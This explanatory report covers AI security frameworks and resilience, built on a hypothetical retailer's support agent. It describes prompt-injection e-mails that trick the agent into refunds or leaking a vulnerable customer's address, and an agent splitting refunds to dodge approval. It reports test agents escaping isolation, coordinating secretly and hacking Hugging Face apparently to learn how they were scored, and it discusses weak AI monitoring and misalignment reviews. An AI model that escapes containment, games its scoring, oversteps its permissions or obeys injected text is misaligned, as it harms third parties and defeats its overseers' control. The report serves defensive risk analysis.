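Older matches also need checking, since OWASP published a 2026 edition of its top ten for language models on 3 August.

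### What frameworks require against prompt injection

Most of these documents cover prompt injection, directly or under a broader heading, but the responses they set out differ a great deal. Some only give advice. For example, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends several layers of defence, including hardened input handling. The table compares this advice with other frameworks.

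| Framework | What it contributes | What the retailer could show |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A name for the technique and possible mitigations | An entry on its attack map |
| AI RMF, MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluation and documentation of security | A report that 12 of 300 test e-mails obtained a refund |
| SP 800-53, as selected in SAFE-AI | Six controls on the AI platform | Permission settings, logs and filter rules |
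| ISO/IEC 42001 | An assessment of effects on people and a justified choice of controls | The assessment and the statement of applicability |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human oversight and resistance to attack, for high-risk systems | Nothing for the support agent, but a good deal for the instalment assistant |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Incident reporting and control of suppliers | Nothing, because the retailer is not a financial firm |
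| Cloud Security Alliance | Advice on layered defence | A filter combined with a clerk's approval |

As with MEASURE 2.7, the retailer could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still be vulnerable to the attack. Only the SP 800-53 row leads directly to changes in what the agent can do, but the retailer still decides what counts as the minimum permissions. A crosswalk can put all these entries on one line because they concern the same attack, although they differ in who has to comply and to what extent.

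### What a match proves

A match between two entries means that somebody judged them to be related. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks submitted by other organisations, and NIST states there that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement, or that either of the documents it compares fully covers the other.

Some crosswalks therefore record how two requirements are related. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) uses a NIST method to do this for the AI RMF's generative AI profile. The method treats each requirement as a set, so two requirements can be equal, one can contain the other, they can overlap, or they can have nothing in common. For example, the rule "The agent can't read the address database" falls within least privilege (AC-06). A company that follows this rule has met part of AC-06, which also covers its staff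 and all its other software.

Chaining overlaps between rules can produce false matches. Suppose the retailer's rule about stripping hidden text overlaps with input validation (SI-10), which also overlaps with a rule that card numbers in a web form must have the right number of digits. A program that joins two crosswalks through SI-10 would report a match between the hidden-text rule and the card-number rule, though they have nothing in common. Containment is safer to chain, because a rule that lies within a second rule also lies within any third rule that contains the second.

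People increasingly use language models to match risks to controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* points out that a model can map one framework to another in minutes and give a plausible reason for every match. However, its output can vary between runs, and no authoritative mapping exists to check it against. A company that relies on a model's mapping could have two people map a sample independently and see how often they agree with each other and with the model.

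Even a perfect match doesn't show that the control exists or works. The retailer could record any of the following as its implementation of AC-06 for refunds. The losses are based on the register's 1,000 attempts a year and 4% success rate.

| What the retailer did | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Wrote a policy that AI systems get only the permissions they need | $3,600 |
| Stopped clerks from changing the agent's settings | $3,600 |
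| Required a clerk's approval for refunds above $30 | $1,200 |
| Took the refund function away from the agent | $0 |

All four would get the same tick in a crosswalk. The second improves security but does nothing against this attack, because the hostile e-mail works without a clerk's account.

Assessment questions can miss a weak control too. AU-06 covers the review of audit records, but the prepared questions in SAFE-AI only cover which records the system generates. A company that keeps excellent logs could answer them well even if nobody reads the logs. For each important match, the retailer should keep a dated test result or setting that an outsider can check.

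### Which ordinary controls carry over to AI

NIST gives the encryption of stored model weights as its example of an ordinary security control that applies to AI unchanged. Some commenters on the draft Cyber AI Profile objected that weight theft, prompt attacks and training-data risks go beyond standard controls. Both positions have merit, because a model can be stolen in more than one way. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk just as it would protect a customer list, but it doesn't stop someone from sending the running model thousands of questions and using the answers to build a copy.

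An ordinary security programme has to cover more once AI is involved. OWASP's *General controls* lists training data, model parameters and the documents a model looks up among the new assets, and warns that autonomous behaviour makes permissions and oversight harder. Most of these assets are files, so access control and backups work on them once they are in the inventory.

How far ordinary controls suffice depends on the attack. The table combines residual risks from Kressel and colleagues with cases at the retailer.

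| Attack or failure | Ordinary control | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure | Emergency power and contingency planning | Yes, with little residual risk |
| Break-in at the server room | Locks and tamper detection | As much as for any other system |
| Stolen password used to edit the returns policy | Login with a second factor, restrictions on change | Largely, except against insiders |
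| Flood of slow messages | Limits on the number of requests | Partly, since some cost and delay remain |
| Poisoned training letters | Checks on origin and content | Partly, since the data used for comparison may itself be unrepresentative |
| Input crafted to fool a classifier | Input validation | No |
| Prompt injection | Input validation, least privilege | Validation can't reliably stop it, but least privilege can limit the damage |

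Ordinary security controls work well for AI systems when a program can apply them without understanding the text. A permission check, for example, works the same way whether the request comes from a clerk, a faulty program or a model that has read a hostile e-mail. Controls are less effective when they have to recognise bad intentions in ordinary language. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST suggests screening input for system commands, much as programs look for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a form. Database commands have a fixed grammar that a program can look for, but a sentence claiming that company policy requires a refund has the same grammar as any other sentence.

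Engineers can sometimes make input validation work as well as it does on a web form by restricting what the input may contain. If the shipping tool may return only status codes, for example, a simple program can reject everything else. Kressel and colleagues likewise recommend strictly defined inputs for plugins. The retailer can't restrict customers' e-mails this way, because people need to describe their problems in their own words.

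Another ordinary control, SI-20 ("tainting"), could help with the case notes by planting data that reveals a leak. The retailer could add notes about an invented customer and have a simple program block any reply that contains the invented address. A match would show that someone had obtained notes they should not see, however they had worded the attack. But the control works only if the attacker happens to get one of the planted notes, so a request for one particular woman's notes would probably not trigger it.

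Least privilege also has a limit, because an agent must keep the permissions its job requires. If the retailer wants its agent to issue small refunds without a clerk, the agent needs permission to issue them, and a fraudster who deceives the agent can use that permission too.

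## How resilience approaches limit the damage of a successful attack

Some hostile e-mails will get past every control the retailer has chosen. Resilience planners accept this and concentrate on how much an attacker can get, how long customers wait and how the company recovers. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues call this defending systems "from the inside out instead of from the outside in" in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (NIST Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2; current edition 2021).

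### The four goals of cyber resiliency

In the guide, NIST defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. NIST assumes that attackers will breach the defences and stay for a long time. It mainly has in mind skilled, well-funded groups that pursue a target for months or years. A customer seeking an undeserved refund is unlike these groups, but an attack on the support agent can also persist. If a clerk pastes a customer's hidden instruction into a case note, it can still mislead the agent months later.

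To anticipate attacks, an organisation keeps its contingency plans and knowledge of threats up to date. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that responds to customers' security incidents, recommends four preparations: catalogue the accounts and keys that an AI system uses, trace its data flows, document how it fails, and build a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the organisation can isolate without stopping its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. At the retailer, staff might turn off only the refund function if refunds rise suddenly, but hold all outgoing replies if one contains a stranger's address.

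The company should also decide in advance how sure staff need to be before they switch the agent off, so that an engineer on night duty doesn't have to work it out during an alarm. Suppose an hour without the agent costs $500 in overtime, and stopping a real attack saves $20,000. Switching the agent off for an hour at each alarm then breaks even when one alarm in 40 is genuine.

An organisation withstands an attack by keeping its essential functions running while the attack continues. NIST points out that this doesn't require detecting the attack. A daily spending limit and narrow permissions still apply even if nobody notices the fraud. "Non-persistence", one of NIST's 14 resilience techniques, means keeping resources only for as long as a task needs them. The retailer could start a fresh session for every e-mail, so that an instruction in one message cannot affect the reply to the next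 customer. Redundancy, another technique, could mean having clerks who can take over the inbox, but a company that has dismissed its clerks because the agent did their work no longer has that backup.

Twelve of the 14 techniques also work when there is no attacker. The spending limit, for example, caps the loss from a software fault that sends the same refund twice.

An organisation recovers from an attack by restoring its functions and data, and NIST considers judging how far to trust what has been restored a key difficulty. Suppose a hostile instruction entered the case notes on 1 March and a clerk notices it on 20 March. The backup from 19 March also contains the instruction. The backup from 28 February is clean, but restoring it would erase 20 days of genuine notes. If the company has logged who wrote each text and when, staff can restore the February backup and add the later notes after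 checking those that quote customers.

Restoring a clean model is harder because the retailer doesn't hold the weights and has to ask the developer for an earlier version, which the developer may no longer offer. If the retailer has tuned the model on poisoned letters, cleaning the archive won't repair the model, so the retailer has to tune it again or return to the untuned version.

An organisation adapts by changing its systems or working methods as technology, threats or its own business change. NIST gives AI as an example of a technology that may force such changes, and warns that changes can alter the attack surface or make a system fragile. If the retailer reacts to a fraud by sending every refund to one experienced clerk, all refunds stop when that clerk is ill.

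### A filter compared with a limit

The retailer's estimate of $40,000 a year for hostile e-mails assumes two successful attacks, each leaking case notes and costing $20,000. If each successful e-mail instead set off a run of refunds that cost $20,000 before anyone noticed, prevention and damage limitation could be compared purely in money.

| Measure | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
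|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Filter that halves successes | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Refund limit | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Both | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The loss with the limit is a fifth of the loss with the filter. To match it, a filter would have to stop 90% of the attacks that now succeed. The limit also depends less on what attackers do. A fraudster who finds wording that the filter misses brings the loss back to $40,000, but no wording can raise a limit that a separate program enforces.

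A ceiling of $30 per refund doesn't help much if the agent can issue a thousand refunds overnight, which would total $30,000. The retailer therefore also needs a ceiling on the daily total. A fraudster could then use up that total by nine in the morning and block refunds for honest customers until midnight, but the retailer can avoid this by sending further requests to a clerk instead of refusing them.

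If the e-mails get the agent to reveal case notes, as in the register, the refund limit doesn't reduce the expected loss, which stays at $40,000. The limit also doesn't prevent a racist reply or a false promise that a tribunal may make the company honour. A similar limit on data would let the agent open only a few customers' notes per conversation. This would reduce the number of people affected, but it wouldn't help the woman in hiding if her notes were among those opened.

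Her case also shows that recovery can do little after a leak, because restoring the company's database won't make her former partner forget the address. The company can still warn her quickly, so the plan needs a safe way to reach her. E-mail would be a poor choice if he can read her account.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, which is a reason to expect some attacks to succeed. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June.

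Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation. An organisation has a policy that divides prompts into acceptable ones and ones it blocks. Its guardrails act as a "checker", which confirms a statement only if there is a proof that it can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument then has five steps:

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
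2. Choose a large number n, and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
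4. This search program is short, because n appears in it only once, as a number. Writing down one million, for instance, takes just 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n would have produced something that no such program can produce. It therefore never finds one, which means that the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

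Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. The reasoning follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A further theorem extends the result to real models, which accept only a limited length of text. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, but far too large to test in full.

### What follows from the proof

The five steps don't fully support that conclusion. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs that could output a prompt. A filter can block the prompt without confirming that statement, and Vassilev takes the prompts in the proof from those the policy already blocks.

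A guardrail that rejects every message is finite, and no prompt gets past it. It is useless, but it shows that the conclusion needs a further condition, such as a requirement to let harmless messages through. There may well be a proof that no filter can let through all harmless messages and block all harmful ones, but these steps don't provide it. For real models, a perfect filter is logically possible, since a complete list of prompts with a verdict on each would in principle be one, but nobody has the resources to compile that list.

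The theorem does not establish how often attackers will find a successful prompt, even if one always exists. It is compatible with the retailer's estimate of two successes a year, but also with a success rate of one in a trillion, at which 200 e-mails a year would produce one success in five billion years. Tests are better evidence that attacks will succeed, especially those in which attackers who adapted their methods broke most of 12 published defences. Because of those tests, the retailer would need a recovery plan even without the proof.

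Vassilev's practical advice is more convincing than the theorem. According to NIST, he recommends that red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, that guardrails be updated to cover what they find, and that systems be built to limit the damage from attacks that still succeed. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have.

A limit on refunds serves the same purpose by lowering the reward. Suppose a fraudster needs 100 tries to find an e-mail that works, and each try costs $30 in time and new accounts. The search costs $3,000, which is worth paying for a reward of $20,000 but not for one of $2,000. If AI lowers the cost of a try to $1, the search costs only $100 and the smaller reward is worth pursuing again. A fraudster can also spread the cost by using the same e-mail on other retailers. The woman's former partner isn't after money, so this kind of deterrence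 may not work on him.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent AI evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations and websites.

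A risk register would have included the danger if it covered losses to outsiders and someone had thought to list the company's own test agents as a threat. The AI RMF includes harm to others among the risks organisations should consider. But a team that estimated likelihood from past incidents would probably have ranked such an attack near the bottom.

Attack surface maps usually focus on where outsiders can get in. In this case the attack started inside, so OpenAI needed to map every network route out of the test environment and every shared space where one agent could leave a message for another. At Hugging Face, an ordinary map of internet-facing systems would have been useful whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent.

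A team planning for resilience would have assumed that the isolation would fail and worked out how staff would notice, how they could stop hundreds of agents at once, and whom they would call at the company under attack. This planning would not have stopped the first agent from escaping, but it might have kept the number of escapes far below 700.

The map of exits looks the most useful of the three, because closing a route blocks an agent whatever its goal. But this judgement is made in hindsight and rests on one incident, and a team that relied only on the map would have had no plan for a route it had missed.

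### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives voluntary guidance on such events. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but parts of it may also suit companies that use such agents. The right-hand column of the table shows how the retailer could apply each practice.

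| Stage | Practice | Possible use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | The agent can reach only the systems it needs |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Clerks practise taking over the inbox |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | An alarm sounds when refunds jump |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Staff set off the alarm on purpose, and the agent can't edit its own logs |
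| Respond | 5. Evidence | The company keeps the e-mail, the tool calls and the model version behind each refund |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | The head of security suspends the agent |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before a restart | Engineers repeat the incident on a copy of the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | The company warns customers whose notes the agent disclosed |
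| Report | 9. Notifying government | It reports a leak of personal data to the authority |
| Report | 10. Public information | It publishes an account that other retailers can learn from |

The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator has set. NSA (2026) gives three examples of the harm: unsanctioned network activity, removal of sensitive data, and break-ins through vulnerabilities the agent discovers. A prompt injection counts as an instruction, so the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The hostile e-mail, the retailer's biggest worry, therefore falls outside the definition, although most of the measures in the table would also help against it.

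The definition would fit an agent that splits a $90 refund into three $30 payments to avoid waiting for a clerk's approval. If the payment system rejected the second payment, the company could record a near-miss. The company would be wise to investigate that too, since the payments might go through next time.

The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. Agents should reach the network through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted destinations. The agencies also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. This assumption is demanding because developers must treat their company's own software much as they would treat an intruder under older guidance.

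Monitoring is a weak point. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is so much data to review. A monitor that runs on a similar model may share the agent's weaknesses. The agencies want both people and AI systems to test the controls, but would allow AI testers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

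Johnson also points to the recommendations on outside auditors and on executives, who should take a larger part in decisions to pause or restart a project after learning about the risks. A small retailer doesn't need single-use infrastructure for one support agent, but it can easily adopt the rule about restarts. The head of customer service will want the agent back quickly, so someone else should confirm that the team has fixed the cause.

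### The companies on the receiving end

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the guidance is written for the organisation whose agents cause the trouble. A company that finds another organisation's agents in its network can't use most of it. The practices are also voluntary, so the victim can't insist on a warning or on access to the developer's logs.

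Practice 8 of the guidance covers coordinating with victims, and under practice 2 developers should set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could save hours, since a victim may notice the attack before the developer does, but the victim first has to work out whose agents are responsible.

Victims can do some of the preparation themselves. SANS, a security training organisation, has a self-assessment that companies can use to check whether their incident plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. It also covers whether the company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process material from the incident. That could happen if the provider's safety filters mistook that material for an attack. The retailer could put the model developer's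 emergency number in its plan and agree in advance which logs it would receive.

### Gaps in incident response

Many organisations would struggle even with an incident in their own systems. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) slides state that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, was promoting its own guidebook in these slides, but NIST's findings are similar.

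NIST's Internal Report 8621 covers its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. In the bulletin on the report, NIST lists updates to SP 800-61, its general incident response guideline, as future work. It revised that guideline only in 2025, tying incident response to all six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST also plans work on monitoring, evidence collection and sharing information about incidents, and may develop resources to help model developers prepare.

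One gap is the evidence needed to investigate an attack. After an ordinary break-in, investigators can often learn a lot from login records. To explain why an AI system issued a strange refund, they also need the text the model read, the results its tools returned and the exact version of the model. The model's developer may hold some of this. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the hostile note behind the refund sat in the document store for six weeks, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how the attack began.

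Some incidents may also fall between two sets of guidance. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides for the workshop announced two workstreams. One updates cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, which would include the hostile e-mails sent to the retailer. The other deals with misuse and malfunction, and focuses on harm to national security and public safety. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds to customers with poor English is malfunctioning, but is neither under attack nor a danger to national security. The retailer should write its own procedure for such cases, starting with who reviews the rejected claims and how customers get their money.

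### Whether resilience excuses weak prevention

A company that expects to be breached may try less hard to prevent it. This even seems sensible based on the calculation for the refund limit. Suppose the filter costs $5,000 a year. Without the limit, the filter saves $20,000 a year and is clearly worth buying. With the limit in place, it saves only $2,000 a year, so the finance director has a reason to cancel it.

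The finance director would be right if the filter only prevented refund fraud, because it would cost $5,000 to save $2,000. But the filter may also stop e-mails that ask for other customers' notes, which the refund limit does not affect, so judging it by a single line of the register is a mistake. Counting only the company's losses is a larger mistake, since limits and insurance can keep those losses small while customers suffer as much as before.

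Resilience plans that focus on keeping the business running can encourage staff to leave an AI agent on when they should switch it off. Japan's AI Safety Institute wants incident response to minimise damage and contribute to business continuity. These aims usually go together, but they conflict if an agent is leaking customers' addresses on the busiest day of the year, because switching it off protects the customers but disrupts the business.

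The main guides recommend prevention as well as limiting damage. NIST includes both among its eight objectives for resilient systems, calling the first "prevent or avoid". NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists "assume breach" and least privilege as principles, and tells organisations to install software updates and strengthen logins immediately. Several measures serve both purposes. For example, taking the address database away from the agent prevents one attack and limits the damage from others.

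Under Vassilev's theorem, suppliers can still block attacks that are already public, and Vassilev recommends updating guardrails to cover them. A supplier whose filter lets a well-known attack through therefore can't excuse the failure by saying that perfect protection is mathematically impossible. The retailer can ask how long the supplier takes to block a newly published attack and test the answer with a few recent examples.

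How much a company can rely on resilience depends on whether it can repair the harm. It can repay a stolen refund, so a refund limit and a good log may be enough even if some fraud continues. It can't take back a leaked address, so removing the addresses from the old case notes still comes before any work on backups or shutdown drills.

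## What banks, companies and AI developers do in practice

US bank examiners may now also consider whether a company can undo a harm when they look at an AI agent. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI. Most other companies have no such examiner, so outsiders usually have to rely on what those companies say about themselves. Some AI developers let outside reviewers check their risk ratings, but the developers help decide what the reviewers can see and publish.

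### The six pillars of the bank framework

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The table's right-hand column applies them to a bank whose support agent works like the retailer's but refunds card fees instead of purchases.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which fees may the agent refund? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens if it pays the wrong person? |
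| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What stops a hostile e-mail from triggering a refund? |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who watches the agent, and who answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can the bank suspend the agent and still answer its mail? |
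| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit | What shows that the refund limit still works? |

The OCC's framework places human oversight and cybersecurity under two pillars each. It starts from consequences, as risk management does, but also draws on the other two approaches. Resilience has its own pillar, and according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may treat how broad an agent's permissions and tools are as part of its attack surface.

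Two details reported by Morrison Foerster would improve the retailer's own plans. First, resilience arrangements may cover outside AI agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels. The retailer's map has no row for the equivalent case, in which a customer's personal assistant program could write to the support agent hundreds of times about one parcel without any hostile intent. Second, monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance. If the support agent handles 50,000 letters a year and gets 99.9% right, it still fails on 50, and the average doesn't show whether it misspelt names or leaked addresses.

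### Why a simple agent can be the greater risk

The OCC suggests classifying an AI system by the potential consequences of failure, how much the system may do on its own (the "transfer of agency") and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

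Suppose a simple program refunds every fee that appears twice in the ledger, and a fault one night duplicates a whole day's entries. If 20,000 customers paid a $15 fee that day, the program pays out $300,000 before anyone arrives at work. By contrast, an advanced model that drafts memos might produce a bad one, which its reader can correct or throw away.

Morrison Foerster list nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions, and dependence on other systems. The system's sophistication is not on the list, but explainability partly reflects it, since a large language model's behaviour is usually harder to explain than that of a short list of rules.

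The OCC's method for sorting systems into tiers is illustrative, so a bank can define its own tiers. The table applies the three main considerations to four systems, with the riskiest first. The order is a judgement, not an official result.

| System | Consequence of failure | What it may do alone | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent that can read old case notes | Lost money, and leaked addresses that nobody can take back | Send replies and issue refunds up to $30 | A clerk approves larger refunds |
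| Simple program that refunds duplicate fees | Lost money, some of it recoverable | Issue any refund that fits its rule | A weekly report |
| Support agent that only drafts replies | A leak or false promise, if a clerk overlooks it | Nothing | A clerk approves every reply |
| Advanced model that drafts internal memos | A bad memo | Nothing | The author reads it |

The support agent ranks first because it has access to the addresses in the case notes. Without that access, it would probably rank below the refund program, which has no limit on its payments. The EU AI Act puts the agent in a low-risk class whether or not it can read the notes.

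The agent in the third row uses the same model as the one in the first, but it is two places lower because a clerk approves each reply, which the framework calls having a human "in the loop". The improvement depends on whether the clerk has time to read each draft. A clerk who approves 400 drafts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds to read each customer's letter and the drafted reply.

With a human "on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that this person needs both the authority and the practical ability to step in. On a fast system, the supervisor is a poor substitute for an automatic limit. If a deceived agent issues a $30 refund every three seconds and its supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice and stop it, the agent will pay out $9,000. An automatic limit of $1,000 a day would stop it in under two minutes.

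### What US banks have to do

None of this is compulsory. Banks are not expected to assess themselves with the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They don't need a separate risk tolerance for AI, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank would therefore log an address leak in its existing records for privacy and operational risk.

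Federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also bar the OCC from taking enforcement action over "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance. Examiners can still criticise specific practices that could harm the bank's soundness, hurt consumers or break the law. The OCC therefore can't take action against a bank merely for having no AI tiers, though it can if the bank's agent gives customers' data to strangers.

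Banks had little federal guidance on AI agents before November. In April the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their older guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the new text excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which introduced the guidance, announced a future public request for information on how banks use such systems. The November framework provides some of the missing guidance, but it covers what examiners should consider and does not tell banks what to do.

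In February the US Treasury issued a glossary and an AI risk management framework for financial firms, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners are therefore more likely to ask a small bank the states' questions than the OCC's.

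Policymakers disagree about how much examiners can achieve with such questions. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that federal regulators have decided to focus their warnings and enforcement on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to drop the change, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

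The regulators have a point, because a bank can produce excellent documents about an agent that still follows instructions in hostile e-mails. But the early signs of trouble with an agent are often failures of process, such as the lack of an owner, unread logs or an untested off switch. These failures may appear before the bank loses any money, so an examiner who has to wait for a material financial risk could end up acting only after a leak.

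The framework is also too new to show results. US examination reports are confidential, so even in a few years the public may not learn how many banks restricted an agent because an examiner asked about it.

### What security chiefs say about permissions

Outside banking, heads of security are reconsidering basic security practices and adding guardrails so that agents with too many permissions don't cause unintended harm. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes them as struggling with the task. The title names the difficulty, which is that an agent without permissions is safe and nearly useless. (A CISO is a chief information security officer.)

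For each permission, the retailer can compare what it would lose by removing it with the harm that would prevent. Fraud through small automatic refunds costs it about $1,200 a year. Suppose the agent also issues 10,000 honest small refunds a year, and a clerk paid $30 an hour would need three minutes for each. Removing the refund function would then cost $15,000 a year in wages to prevent $1,200 of fraud. Removing the permission to read old case notes would eliminate the most serious danger on the register, and if the agent needs those notes for one letter in fifty, clerks could answer those letters instead.

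A general instruction to "limit agents' permissions" does not reflect this difference. A company could follow it by removing the refund function, which makes the agent much less useful, and still let the agent read the notes because nobody thinks of reading as an action.

Statements about permissions are also hard to check from outside. A security chief who says that the company restricts its agents may mean that it has a written policy, a setting or a tested limit. Surveys that ask whether a company has a policy have the same weakness, and those from firms that sell permission-management software deserve extra caution. Asking how many permissions an agent has and how many it used in the past 90 days would be more informative. If an agent has twelve permissions and used seven, the company can probably remove the other five without disrupting the agent's work.

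Some companies will prefer to pass the loss to an insurer. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. A company can't judge how likely it is to be sued from that growth rate without knowing how many lawsuits there were at the start. The finding about gaps is more useful. Before the retailer writes "insured" next to a risk in its register, somebody should check that the policy covers a payment that the retailer's own agent made.

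### METR's review of Anthropic's risk rating

The developers of the most capable models have published detailed risk assessments, and outsiders have begun to check them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

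Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Unlike the hostile e-mail, it does not require an outsider to deceive the system. Anthropic still had to rate a risk that nobody can measure directly and then act on the rating, as the retailer's finance director does. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its February report.

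The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely or would do little expected harm. Anthropic also claims that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and that its list of threats is sufficient. The last claim is similar to the retailer's hope that its attack map has no missing rows.

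Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, the independent evaluator that also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Because of examples that the public version leaves out, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

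The company and its reviewers agreed on the rating but disagreed about the reason, which determines how long the rating will last. The retailer can call address leaks unlikely because the agent has no access to addresses, or because a filter catches most hostile e-mails. The first reason holds until somebody restores the access, and the second until a fraudster finds wording that gets past the filter. A rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds until a more capable model arrives, which may take only months at the leading developers. It makes sense to record the reason for each rating in the risk register, along with the change that would invalidate the rating.

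The review also shows a limit of the bank framework. The OCC can largely disregard sophistication because a bank's agent normally stays within its permissions, which cap the damage. A capable agent may find ways around its permissions, for instance by splitting one large refund into several small ones, and its sophistication then affects the consequences. For the retailer's agent, permissions are probably still a better guide to risk than sophistication, if a separate program enforces them.

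### When several checks share a weakness

Companies often combine several weaker findings to support a stronger claim. Anthropic does this to support the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Tests of the finished models and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment unlikely, while the training of these particular models and experience with deliberately hostile training each make it somewhat unlikely.

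Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose two tests would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. Both would miss it one time in 25 if their failures are independent, but still one time in five if they fail for the same reason, in which case the second test adds nothing.

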